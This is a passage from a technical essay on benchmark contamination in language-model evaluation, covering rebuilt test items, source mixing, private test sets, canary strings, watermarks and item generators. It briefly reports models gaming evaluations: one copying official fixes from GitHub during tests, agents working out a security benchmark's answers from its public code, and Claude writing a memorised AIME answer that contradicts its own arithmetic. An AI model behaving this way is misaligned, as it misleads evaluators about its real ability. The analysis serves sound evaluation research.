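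Some alterations also make the answer doubtful. In another part of the GSM-Symbolic study, the researchers added a clause meant to be irrelevant, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a similar test of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where the original researchers worked, had not released those questions, so Opus wrote new clauses for 945 questions. GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the clauses as truly irrelevant. One of the rejected clauses said that an item had cost €12 the month before, so a solver might use either that price or the current one. The drop on all 945 questions was close to the original one, but on the 117 it was at most 2 points and indistinguishable from zero. This is not an exact replication, because the clauses were not Apple's, but it gives benchmark builders a strong reason to check the answers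 to altered items before using them.

### New problems in GSM1k

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built GSM1k, a new test in the style of GSM8K. They used only human writers, to avoid contamination through a model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that took a requested number of steps to solve. The team started with 2,108 problems and discarded any for which a second person, working without the intended solution, reached a different answer. That left 1,419, of which 1,375 passed a general audit. The new answers tended to be slightly larger than GSM8K's, so the team selected 1,205 problems whose answers were similar in size to GSM8K's.

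The models with the largest drops scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Almost every version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, while leading models such as GPT-4 and Claude showed little or no drop. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower but still solved more than half of GSM1k, so it could solve new problems, though not as well as its GSM8K score suggested.

The leading models may have avoided a drop because their developers filtered training data more carefully, or because the models could solve such problems without recall. The team leaned towards the second explanation, since Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop and the company seems unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone. Memorisation also could not have inflated the leading models' scores by much, because they could already solve nearly all such problems.

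Models that assigned higher probability to the GSM8K test questions tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36. This fits partial memorisation, but there were exceptions. One Mistral model tuned for mathematics had a large drop although it assigned the test questions a fairly low probability. The Llemma models had almost no drop, although their public training data contained a few GSM8K items. Zhang, Da and colleagues suggest that developers may also have trained on similar problems, or chosen which version of a model to release by its GSM8K score. The drop therefore measures how much better a model does on the public test than on the new one, whatever the reason, and builders cannot treat it as the share of items that leaked.

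### A retro-holdout for TruthfulQA

A holdout is a set of items that a builder draws from the same source as the public test and keeps secret. In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) tried to construct one for a test that was already public. They call this a retro-holdout. They used TruthfulQA's non-adversarial questions about common misconceptions. Each time, they drew an original question at random and wrote a new one with a similar topic and sentence structure, without using language models.

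They then revised the set until it passed four tests of similarity to the original. Of the 20 models they tested, some scored up to 16 points lower on the new questions. The drop was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B.

These results look worse for leading models than the GSM1k results, probably in part because the test covers facts rather than arithmetic. A strong model can work out a new arithmetic problem but cannot deduce an obscure fact, so scores on a rebuilt knowledge test depend heavily on which facts the builder picks. If the new misconceptions are less widely discussed online than the old ones, models will do worse on them even if they never saw TruthfulQA.

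Haimes and colleagues left out TruthfulQA's adversarial questions because they could not recreate them. TruthfulQA's builders had selected those questions by removing ones that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly, and that version is no longer available. A set written without the same filter would probably be easier. Builders who filter items against a model should therefore keep enough unfiltered drafts, or keep access to the model, so that they can repeat the process.

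### Checking difficulty and answers

The drop from an original test to a rebuilt one has at least two parts:

Drop = inflation on the original + extra difficulty of the rebuilt test

A builder can estimate how much harder the rebuilt test is from the scores of people or models that have not seen the original. Suppose a recent model falls from 84% on the original to 75% on the rebuilt test, and an older model that predates the original falls from 52% to 48%. The rebuilt test is then about 4 points harder, and the other 5 points of the recent model's drop are inflation in its original score. This assumes that the extra difficulty affects both models equally, which may not hold if their abilities are very different.

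The two studies tested for equivalence in overlapping ways.

| Check | GSM1k and GSM8K | Retro-holdout and TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| People try to pick out the new item | 21.8% correct; guessing gives 20% | 31.3% correct; guessing gives 33.3% |
| People solve both sets | 4.36 new and 4.07 original problems in 15 minutes | Not reported |
| A trained classifier separates the sets | Slightly better than chance on 50 GSM1k items | 53.7% correct; guessing gives 50% |
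| Older models answer both sets | Little difference for two models | Differences of 1.2 to 3.3 points for three models |

Haimes and colleagues ran the classifier check on GSM1k, using the 50 problems that were public at the time. Their result shows that people can overlook differences that a program detects. It doesn't show that GSM1k is harder, and the people who solved both sets found it slightly easier, if anything.

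Passing such a test is limited evidence, because a small or noisy comparison can miss a real difference. Two of the three older models in the TruthfulQA check had error margins of 7 to 8 points, so the check could have missed much of the difficulty gap it was meant to detect. Older models can also be too weak to reveal a difference in difficulty. Haimes and colleagues point out that a primary school pupil might get the same mark on two mathematics tests even if only one included university questions.

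It is better to decide in advance how large a score difference between the original and rebuilt items is acceptable, say 2 points, and to require the whole confidence interval to fall within that limit. This takes many items. If an unexposed model scores about 80% on each of two separate sets, the margin of error on the difference is about 11 points with 100 items per set and 3.5 points with 1,000. Pairing each rebuilt item with its original can narrow the margin.

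For the chart item, the builder should also match the features that affect how hard the chart is to read, including the number of lines and crossings, the spacing of the axis labels and the closeness of the wrong options. If the lines are 0.6 percentage points apart in the original crossing year and only 0.1 apart in the altered one, a drop in score may reflect difficulty reading the chart more than memorisation.

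Checking the answers is easier when the builder generates the data, because a script can find the crossing year and confirm that there is only one. The script can also put the original values into the template and check that the original answer comes out, as Mirzadeh and colleagues did. They also reviewed ten random versions of each template by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models answered correctly. For a chart, someone should answer the question from the finished image alone, because a label may hide the crossing even when the data is right.

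New questions written by a model need the closest review. In one example from Sun and colleagues, the original science question is what hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide produce when they react. The rebuilt question is how that reaction compares with other neutralisation reactions, which is much harder and has no single short answer.

### Same papers, different questions

*Test of Time* instead compares different ways of turning the same source material into questions. Zhang and colleagues collected 20,277 papers in mathematics and physics from May 2023 to June 2025 and found 1,098 with suitable theorems. OpenAI's o4-mini turned the theorems into problems that needed more than five steps of reasoning. Human reviewers rejected 47 of the 1,690 drafts, leaving 1,643.

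Accuracy on these problems rose by an average of 2.19 points after the models' cutoff dates (95% interval 0.61 to 3.78), whereas exposure should produce a decline.

The researchers then had o4-mini make fill-in-the-blank questions from 400 of the same papers, hiding five meaningful terms in each abstract. They also ran two tests on other material. In one, o4-mini reworded multiple-choice questions about dated events from Wikipedia but kept the answer options. The table shows how accuracy changed after the cutoff.

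| Questions | Change after the cutoff, in points |
|---|---|
| Model-written problems from papers (average of eight models) | +2.2 |
| Blanks in abstracts of 400 of the same papers (three models) | −0.7, −1.5, −2.3 |
| Blanks in abstracts from an earlier benchmark (three models) | −3.5, −3.8, −5.3 |
| Wikipedia events, original wording (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini) | −1.0, −2.7, −7.6 |
| Wikipedia events, reworded (same models) | +2.8, −0.6, −5.0 |

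The other test used 400 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. o4-mini again rewrote the problems, changing names, settings and test values while keeping them solvable with the original algorithm. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on original problems published after their training cutoffs than on earlier ones, but their scores on the rewritten problems did not clearly decline after the cutoffs.

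The contrast on the same papers is suggestive but small. After the cutoff, the three models that filled in the blanks all scored higher on the model-written problems, by 1.5 to 5.1 points depending on the subject. Their scores on the blanks fell by 0.7 to 2.3 points, but with 2,000 blanks the margin of error on each difference is at least 4 points, so these declines could be due to chance. The larger declines on the earlier benchmark's papers are more convincing.

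Zhang and colleagues also looked for a mechanism in OLMo 2 7B, whose training data is public. They made one fill-in-the-blank question and one model-written question from each of 40 papers in that data. They then used influence functions, which estimate how much the model's probability of giving an answer would change if a particular document had counted slightly more in training. Among 10,000 sampled documents, the source paper was the most influential for 31 of the 40 fill-in-the-blank questions but for only 7 of the model-written ones. It was in the top three for all 40 fill-in-the-blank questions and for 10 of the model-written ones.

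### Weaker recall or a hidden sign

Zhang and colleagues think that rewriting changed the material so much that models could no longer connect the questions with their training data. The influence results support this, as do the LiveCodeBench and Wikipedia tests, which compare two versions of the same items, so a change in difficulty over time cannot by itself explain why the decline shrank. In the Wikipedia test, rewording raised the result for all three models by 2.0 to 3.9 points.

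It is also possible that rewriting hides the usual sign of contamination and leaves much of the benefit in place. The change after a cutoff combines two effects:

Change after cutoff = how much easier the newer questions are − benefit of exposure on the older ones

If the newer questions were 5 points easier, an increase of 2.19 points would mean that exposure was still worth 2.81 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that recent papers may yield easier questions, and they state that the lack of a decline does not rule out contamination. Practice could also prevent a decline. If training on old competition problems helps a model equally with new ones, its accuracy will be the same on both sides of the cutoff even though the whole score is inflated.

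The influence results are also inconclusive. The missing words in an abstract come directly from the source paper, so a strong link between the answer and that paper is almost guaranteed, while a multi-step problem may draw on many documents. The researchers measured how much the paper affected the answer's probability, not how many more questions the model got right because it had trained on the paper. In the Wikipedia test, some of the decline is missing knowledge rather than lost recall, because a model cannot know about events after its training cutoff.

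Both explanations are probably right, but for different items. Similarly, paraphrasing removed the gain on recited MATH solutions but left most of the gain on MMLU questions. When a rebuilt item keeps the same answer, as the reworded Wikipedia questions and the redrawn chart do, a model may still reach that answer from the remaining details.

A builder could distinguish between the explanations with an open-weight model by training one copy on the source documents and another on unrelated documents of the same kind. If the first copy does better on the original items but both do equally well on the rebuilt ones, rebuilding has weakened recall. If the first copy does better on both, training on the sources still helps with the rebuilt items. Both copies answer the same questions, so the result does not depend on whether newer material is easier, as it would in a comparison across a cutoff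 date.

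## Drawing items from several sources

Builders can also limit inflation by choosing where their items come from. "Using several sources" can mean two different things.

Mixing across items means taking each item from a single source but using different sources for different items. For example, the charts might come from the statistics office, a port authority and a hospital. A model that trained on the labour market report may recall the answers to the statistics office's charts, but the report does not help it with the others.

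A builder can combine sources within an item by writing a question that needs facts from several documents. For example, the builder could put a rent survey next to the unemployment chart and ask which region had the highest rents in the year when unemployment first fell lower on the Coast than in the North. A model that recalls from the report that the year was 2018 still has to find the rents.

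### How mixing changes inflation

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of having trained on any given source, and that training on a source adds 20 points to its accuracy on that source's items. If a benchmark draws on one source, the model's score has a 30% chance of being inflated by 20 points, so the expected inflation is 6 points. If the benchmark draws equal numbers of items from five sources, each source the model trained on adds 4 points to its score. On average it will have trained on 1.5 of them, so the expected inflation is still 6 points.

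Mixing does reduce the spread around that average. For k equal sources with independent exposure, the standard deviation of inflation is

σ = g·√(p(1 − p)/k)

where p is the probability of exposure and g is the gain. It falls from about 9.2 points with one source to about 4.1 with five.

| Exposed sources out of five | Inflation, in points | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16.8% |
| 1 | 4 | 36.0% |
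| 2 | 8 | 30.9% |
| 3 | 12 | 13.2% |
| 4 or 5 | 16 or 20 | 3.1% |

Mixing sources lowers the chance of the full 20-point inflation from 30% to 0.2%, but raises the chance of at least some inflation from 30% to 83%. It therefore suits a builder who can tolerate a small error but not a large one. Using only the least exposed source gives the best chance of a completely clean test.

Adding sources lowers expected inflation only if the new sources are less likely to be exposed than the original. Expected inflation drops to 2.8 points if each of the four new sources has a 10% chance of exposure, but rises to 10.8 points if each has a 60% chance.

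Exposure seems to vary by source. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) estimated contamination at 1.6% for CommonsenseQA and 12.4% for HellaSwag, two tests of everyday reasoning. It suggested that the rates differed because WikiHow, a source of HellaSwag, is more popular than ConceptNet, the source of CommonsenseQA. The effect of exposure on scores varies too. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta estimated that 85% of HellaSwag overlapped with its training data and that this raised scores by 14 to 15 points, while 52% overlap on Natural Questions had almost no effect. The two HellaSwag estimates come from different methods, so a builder should compare sources only within one analysis.

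The sources also need to supply similar numbers of items. If one source supplies 80% of the items and four others supply 5% each, the standard deviation is 7.4 points, about the same as it would be with one and a half equal sources.

### Sources from the same crawl

These calculations assume that exposure to one source says nothing about exposure to another. This is unlikely for five public websites, because a developer who uses a large web crawl may collect all of them. If ρ is the correlation between exposure to any two sources, the standard deviation becomes

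σ = g·√(p(1 − p)·[1/k + (1 − 1/k)ρ])

| Correlation between sources | Standard deviation with five sources, in points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 |
| 0.8 | 8.4 |
| 1 | 9.2 |

Adding more sources helps little once they are correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, even 100 sources leave a standard deviation of 6.5 points.

Data filters can increase the correlation between leaks from different sources. In *GAPERON*, a report on a family of open French and English models, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) hid 35 benchmark items among 99,965 web documents and ranked them all with four quality classifiers, which developers use to decide which pages to keep. The classifier used for OLMo 2's data put every item from MMLU and GSM8K in the top 5%. If a developer keeps only that top 5%, any such leaked items become about 20 times more common in the training data. Such a classifier seems to favour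 short questions with worked answers, so it could favour leaked items from many sources at once.

Exposure can also depend on a few datasets. *K2-Horizon* reports that about two thirds of the documents K2 Team removed for matching benchmarks came from four datasets, two of them web datasets. A developer who includes one such dataset could therefore expose items from many sources.

A builder should look for sources that would reach a developer by different routes. Charts from a printed archive, a company's internal records and a newly commissioned survey are less likely to end up in training data together than charts from five statistics offices' websites. The builder can also search several open corpora to see which sources tend to appear together, though these corpora often share web data and may not resemble a closed model's training data.

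### Benchmarks that mix sources

Benchmark builders have mixed sources to limit contamination, but they have not measured the effect of mixing separately. For *MMLU-CF*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from more than 3,000 web domains, partly to limit exposure. They kept 20,000 questions from more than 1,000 domains. GPT-4o scored 73.4% on MMLU-CF and 88.0% on MMLU.

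Mixing may have had little to do with that drop. Zhao and colleagues chose harder questions, then reworded them, shuffled the options and sometimes replaced an option with "None of the other choices". Without the rewording, shuffling and replacement, GPT-4o scored 79.8%. The remaining 8.2-point difference from MMLU could come from the harder questions, the change of sources, or both. All the questions also came from public websites, so a model trained on questions from one source may be much more likely to have been trained on questions from the others.

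*The Mighty ToRR* (2025) describes a benchmark on reasoning about tables and argues that the benchmark's variety of datasets and creators makes contamination less likely. It does not measure this and acknowledges that contamination may still affect the results.

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 programming tasks from 41 code repositories, with at most 100 from each, so that a model could not gain much from being especially good at one repository. The public part has 731 tasks from 11 repositories. Another 276 tasks come from 18 private repositories that the team bought from start-ups. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

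| Model | Public repositories | Private start-up repositories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% |

All six models did worse on the private code, as they would if exposure during training had raised their scores on the public tasks. But Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of commercial code. Difficulty also varied within the public part, where every model solved fewer than 10% of tasks in some repositories and some models solved more than half in others.

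The spending limits may also have differed. The public results in the table had a limit of $2 per task, and the team does not state whether the private ones did. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% of the same public tasks in the team's main results, which mention no such limit. A difference in spending limits could therefore produce a much larger gap than any in the table.

These scores are now out of date. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, report that Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the revised public tasks, so its scores can barely differ between repositories. They had to repair or remove 480 of the original 731 tasks. Many of the repairs were to grading files, including scripts for the four Go repositories, so faulty grading may explain some of the earlier differences between repositories.

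No one seems to have run a controlled test of mixing sources. Bordt and colleagues evaluated their deliberately contaminated models on seven benchmarks together, but every group of inserted questions contained all seven in the same proportions. A proper test would add randomly chosen whole sources to the training data in each of many runs, then compare single-source and mixed benchmarks of equal size and difficulty. This would show whether training on one source also raises scores on the others. The arithmetic above assumes that it does not.

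### Comparing scores by source

Mixing sources also lets a builder compare a model's scores on items from each source. An unusually high score on one source may be a sign that the model saw its items in training.

The clearest example is HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the right ending for a short passage. Some passages are captions from ActivityNet, a collection of videos, and others come from WikiHow's instructions. Godey and colleagues noticed that their models were well behind others on HellaSwag and suspected that other developers had trained on more WikiHow pages. They scored the two sources separately. They also searched OLMo 2's training data for the last sentence of WikiHow passages followed by the correct ending, and found exact matches for 19% of the WikiHow items.

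| Model | ActivityNet | WikiHow | Gap, in points | WikiHow items found in OLMo 2's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 63.2% | 77.7% | 14.5 | 79.6% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 59.7% | 72.4% | 12.7 | 76.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 56.3% | 67.3% | 11.0 | 67.8% |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 53.3% | 62.3% | 9.0 | 64.0% |
| CroissantLLM | 50.7% | 54.9% | 4.2 | 55.8% |
| Gaperon-Young 1.5B | 48.8% | 53.8% | 5.0 | 55.9% |

Most of Gaperon's deficit against the stronger models came from WikiHow, but exact copies explain little of the 12.7-point gap between sources. If OLMo 2 had scored no better on the matched items than on the other WikiHow items, its WikiHow accuracy would have been only about 1 point lower. Near-copies and general familiarity with WikiHow could account for more. Godey and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell whether leakage explains the gap or the stronger models are better at WikiHow items.

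The matched items also seem slightly easier, since the other models in the table scored 0.5 to 2.1 points higher on them than on WikiHow as a whole, though those models may have trained on the same pages. The same problem arose when the team looked for MMLU questions in OLMo 2's data. OLMo 2 7B and Gaperon-Young 8B both scored 6.2 points higher on the questions the team found than on the rest, and EuroLLM 9B scored 6.4 points higher. Either those questions are easier or all three models had seen them.

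A small gap does not rule out exposure either. If the whole benchmark file leaks, a model trained on it may improve equally on items from every source.

### Separating exposure from difficulty

As with rebuilt tests, a score gap between two sources can reflect difficulty as well as inflation. HellaSwag's sources probably differ a lot in difficulty. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label flaws in all 10,042 validation items. All the models they tested did better on the WikiHow items.

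| Flaw | ActivityNet | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|
| Language errors in the passage | 46.1% | 23.6% |
| Incoherent passage | 9.0% | 1.6% |
| More than one correct ending | 11.7% | 6.2% |
| An implausible wrong ending | 67.8% | 93.3% |

The first three flaws tend to make an item harder, and they are more common in ActivityNet. An implausible wrong ending makes an item easier, because a model can reject it without using the passage. Some of these labels are unreliable, as two human annotators agreed only 40% of the time on whether a wrong ending was implausible in a sample of 100 items. The flaws could still explain why the gap is larger for stronger models, which may gain less from their extra ability on items with confusing passages or several good answers.

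*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) also found that, across 219 models, the relationship between features of the endings and difficulty differed between the two sources. It found no sign of such a difference for features of the passages.

An older model that never saw the source can be a misleading baseline. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the test, reports that BERT-Large scored 54.7% on ActivityNet and 42.9% on WikiHow, the reverse of the current pattern. Subtracting BERT-Large's gap from Gemma's would attribute about 26 points to exposure. But Zellers and colleagues had used BERT-Large to select wrong endings that would fool it, so its scores partly reflect that selection. People found WikiHow slightly easier, with 96.5% correct against 94.0% on ActivityNet.

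A better control is to alter the items from every source in the same way and compare how much the scores fall. Chen, Yang and colleagues did this with programming tasks in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026). They reworded the task descriptions, renamed files and functions, reordered code and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did. On SWE-bench Verified, these changes lowered the success rates of the four models they tested by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. On tasks created after the models' release, the same changes did not lower the success rate, although the models used more steps or tokens.

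This is good evidence that the alterations do not simply make every task harder. It does not show whether the models had memorised the SWE-bench tasks or only knew the well-known repositories they came from. Public repositories can also help a model during the test. Dan and colleagues describe a model that copied official fixes from GitHub on 351 solved tasks. When they blocked access to GitHub, the model still solved only 237 of them.

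*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) similarly compares each item with a paraphrase. This avoids comparing newer models with older ones, which differ in both ability and exposure. But a paraphrase reveals only the part of the gain that depends on wording, and Chai and colleagues found that this part can be very small on multiple-choice questions.

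For a chart benchmark, the builder could change the values in charts from every source by the same rules. If a model's accuracy then falls by 9 points on the statistics office's charts and by 2 points on the others, the extra 7-point drop suggests exposure to the office's material. The builder should check that the new charts are equally readable and set the same spending and time limits for all charts.

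Comparisons of accuracy between sources are imprecise when each source supplies few items. With 200 items from each of five sources and accuracy around 75%, the margin of error on the difference between one source and the other four is about 7 points. A builder who tests all five sources at the usual 5% significance level also has roughly a one-in-five chance of finding at least one apparent anomaly by chance alone.

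### Combining sources within an item

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, recommend using questions that require several sources to answer when the source documents are in the training data. One of their examples is a private genomics benchmark made from published case reports. They do not measure how well this works.

A simple calculation suggests that drawing an item from several sources may help less than it seems to. Suppose the question about unemployment and rents supplies both documents, and a model reads each one correctly 80% of the time. Without exposure to the documents in training, it answers 64% of such questions correctly. If it remembers the fact it needs from one document, accuracy rises to 80%, and if it remembers both, to 100%. If the model has an independent 30% chance of remembering each fact, exposure inflates its expected accuracy by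 10.0 points, to 74.0%.

If a single document had contained the whole answer to an equally difficult question, the same 30% chance would have led to an average inflation of 10.8 points. Combining documents therefore hardly lowers the average in this example, but it limits what a model gains from any one document to 16 points instead of 36.

Using several documents gives less protection if they tend to appear in training data together. The chance that a model remembers both facts is 9% if exposure to each is independent, but 19.5% if the correlation is 0.5. A newspaper article that discusses unemployment and rents together could also reveal the whole answer, so the builder should search for documents that already combine the facts. If the benchmark file itself leaks, using several documents gives no protection, because the file contains the final answer.

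## What these steps leave open, and which other measures cover it

Normalising, rebuilding and mixing change the items or their sources. They do not stop a developer from training on the new items once the builder publishes them, or a model with web access from looking up an answer. To choose other measures, a builder needs to know how a model could get such help. Angulo and colleagues sort contamination this way, by the precaution each kind gets around.

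### Five routes to a higher score

Their taxonomy has five routes:

- **The item itself.** The training data include the test item in some form, which may be a paraphrase or a translation.
- **Source material.** The benchmark never leaked, but the model trained on the document from which the builder made the item.
- **A later-known outcome.** The item asks for a prediction, and the model's training data are recent enough to include the result.
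- **The general pattern.** The item is new, but the model has practised so many similar ones that it can skip the intended reasoning.
- **Answers found during the test.** The model gets the answer from the web, a file or a tool while it is taking the test.

The last route raises the score in the same way, but it is not strictly contamination because nothing entered the training data.

Angulo and colleagues separate exposure to the item from exposure to its source material by asking whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. A forum post about the chart question would not exist without the benchmark, so it counts as exposure to the item. The sentence under the chart in the labour market report would exist anyway, so it counts as source material. The chart item is about the past, so it has no later-known outcome. It would have one if the builder asked which region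 would have the lowest unemployment in 2025.

The general pattern is the hardest route to define, since practice on line charts is legitimate preparation. Angulo and colleagues set no threshold, but they want evaluators to decide in advance on some changes that should not matter, such as new names and numbers, and to report scores on both the original and changed versions. A difference beyond chance is evidence that the model relied on a familiar pattern, although scores may also differ because the new numbers are harder, as they were in GSM-Symbolic.

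The table shows what the evidence on the three steps implies for these routes. "Rebuilding" means giving an asset new values and a new answer. Redrawing a chart from the same data would not have most of the effects listed in that column.

| Route | Normalising | Rebuilding | Mixing sources across items |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item itself | Weakened: word-for-word recall suffers, but the answer is the same | Blocked: the old answer is now wrong | Untouched: a leaked benchmark file contains items from every source |
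| Source material | Untouched: the report still gives the answer | Blocked: the report gives a different answer | Weakened: each report helps only with its own items |
| Later-known outcome | Untouched: the event is the same | Blocked: invented data have no real outcome | Untouched: recent training data can reveal outcomes from every source |
| General pattern | Untouched: the type of question is the same | Weakened: a memorised solution fails, but practice still helps | Weakened at best: varied items share fewer patterns, but nobody has measured the effect |
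| Answers found during the test | Weakened: a search for the old wording fails, but the topic leads to the source | Weakened: old answers mislead, but the new ones may be online too | Untouched: the model can look up each item separately |

Two of the "blocked" cells apply only under certain conditions. Rebuilding protects against exposure to the item only until the new version enters training data. It also cannot fix a forecasting test, because invented data leave no real event to predict.

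### Keeping the items private

A builder with a private test set publishes scores and perhaps a few sample items, and withholds the rest. According to Angulo and colleagues, this prevents only exposure to the items themselves, so a model that trained on the labour market report could still recall the answer to a private question about the report's chart.

Even that protection depends on where the model runs. A builder can test an open-weight model on their own computers, but to test a closed-weight model they must send every question to its developer. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets by testing closed models through web interfaces. These questions may come without answers, but a developer could easily get answers from another model or a person. A contract may forbid training on API traffic, but the builder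 cannot check whether the developer complies.

A builder with 1,000 private items could limit the damage by testing models on 200 at a time and retiring each batch afterwards. Smaller batches make the scores less precise. At 80% accuracy, the margin of error rises from about 2.5 percentage points with 1,000 items to 5.5 with 200.

In *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) object that private tests make independent checks harder. They also argue that a central tester limits how often developers can test and adds costs that burden open-source projects most. One remedy they discuss is to combine a private test with a private model in a secure computing environment, but companies are often unwilling to share a model's parameters.

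### Writing items after the cutoff

Items about events after a model's training cutoff protect against exposure to the item, its source material and its outcome, provided the date is right. A recent example is LiveBrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, like the older BrowseComp, but uses only facts from the previous 90 days. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that every model tested scored below 2% on it without tools. With tools, scores were about 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp. People took about as long on both tests and solved a similar number of questions, so greater difficulty probably doesn't explain the drop.

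The weak point is the developer's stated cutoff date, which scores cannot confirm, given what Zhang and colleagues found. The date a model version became available is more reliable. An item written after that date cannot have been in that version's training data, unless the provider has since changed the model behind the same name.

The protection from new items lasts for one generation of models. Al-Lawati and colleagues point out that new public items soon enter training data, and that constantly changing the test makes it harder to track progress over several years. New items also don't address the general pattern.

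### Canary strings and watermarks

A canary string is a unique run of characters that a builder puts in the benchmark's files so that developers can recognise those files and leave them out of training. BIG-bench introduced the practice in 2022, and many later benchmarks included its string in their own files. A canary covers only exposure to the item, and only if developers filter for it. The labour market report never had one, and copies of the item can lose it, for example when a student retypes the chart question on a forum.

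Canary strings have a poor record. *reasons to care about canary strings* lists five models in which BIG-bench's string has turned up, the latest being Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Google chose to search for the text of benchmark questions rather than filter on canaries. That should catch the student's post, which a canary filter would miss, but only if Google knows about the benchmark. Developers could use both methods, since a canary filter can catch benchmarks they have never heard of.

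*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* infers from the recited string that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. The recitation alone is weak evidence for that, because the string also appears in blog posts about evaluation. It shows that the training data included some text containing the string, but not which text.

Anthropic states in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it did filter on canaries and also searched for matching text, so nobody outside the company knows why the model can still recite the string. Anthropic also found that rephrased questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, had survived all its filters, along with official solutions and answers written by models. In one published example, Claude's working ended with the sum 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671, but Claude wrote 237, the correct answer to the problem.

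Canaries can also help to detect leaks. *AgentFairBench* (2026) describes a benchmark that puts the same string in its public repository and on every private item. A program searches a model's output for exact copies of the string, then for near-copies, measured by the number of single-character edits. The builders reason that if a developer never had access to the repository and its model still produces the string, the private items have leaked. But a developer can rarely rule out having crawled a public repository. Using different strings for the public and private parts would make the result much easier to interpret.

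A watermark is harder to remove than a canary. The builder rewords the questions with a model that slightly favours certain words, chosen with a secret key, and later tests whether another model also favours them. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) describes trials on 1-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on 10 billion tokens that included watermarked benchmarks. Like a canary, a watermark can reveal that a model was trained on the builder's text, but it does not prevent such training and cannot reveal training on the source report.

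### Publishing a generator

A builder can also publish the program that makes the items. For the chart benchmark, the program would generate random unemployment rates, plot them, calculate the crossing year and choose the incorrect answer options. Each evaluator could then produce a fresh set. A model could no longer answer by recalling old items or real reports, and anyone could inspect the rules for making the items.

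Angulo and colleagues argue that a published generator also reduces reliance on the general pattern. This seems doubtful if the generator has only a few templates, because a developer can run it and train on millions of its charts. The model might then do very well on this kind of chart but no better on others. Keeping some templates private would help reveal this difference.

Published code can also reveal answers during a test. Angulo and colleagues describe agents that worked out how a security benchmark generated its answers, which was possible because its code was public. Builders should therefore keep the random seeds secret until the test is over.

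### Releasing items in a form unsuited to training

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing benchmarks in a form that a model can answer but cannot learn from. Their idea relies on how a transformer, the design behind most current language models, processes a prompt. Each of its L layers computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value, and stores them in a cache. To start answering, the model needs only this cache and one more vector, the state of the last prompt token just before the final layer. For a prompt of t tokens, the builder would release

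(K and V for tokens 1 to t in all L layers; h; Y)

where K and V are the keys and values, h is the extra vector and Y is the correct answer in plain text. Ordinary pretraining needs the tokens of the question, which the release leaves out. The builder would prepare the cache with one widely used model, and evaluators would translate it for others with a mathematical mapping between the models' internal representations.

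The proposal could protect against accidental training on the item, but a determined developer could get around it. Al-Lawati and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can reconstruct prompts from the caches of models with an older form of attention, though much less easily with newer forms. It may be easier to load the cache into the original model and add an instruction to repeat the question. A developer could also train a model to produce Y from the cache without reconstructing the question.

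Outsiders cannot normally load a cache into a closed-weight model, so its developer would have to run the test. For Llama 2 7B, a cache for 100,000 tokens takes 50 gigabytes, or about 350 megabytes with extreme compression. A benchmark of 1,000 items at 200 tokens each would need twice as much space. The format does not suit long conversations or tasks in which the model's actions change what it sees next, and readers cannot check the questions for mistakes. The proposal does not include a trial of the complete system. Even if the system worked perfectly, a model that had trained on the labour market report could still recall the answer, 2018, from it.

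### Testing only fully open models

A builder who tests only fully open models can search the training data for both the item and its source. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025) did this in *Critical Confabulation* for a test in which models fill in missing events in the lives of little-known people. They took their material from a digital archive of Black writing with 20,686 documents. They searched OLMo 2's training data for every sentence in the archive and discarded the 4,499 documents with at least 100 matches.

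That threshold still allows up to 99 matches in a document labelled "unseen", and the audit covers only OLMo 2. The study's highest score, 59.7%, came from GPT-5 Chat, a closed-weight model. A builder who leaves out such models has a much better-documented test but no results for the models most people use.

Open training data can also be contaminated. Godey and colleagues found more contamination in OLMo 2's training data than in its predecessor's, and they suspect that the newer quality filter caused the increase.

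### Answers found during the test

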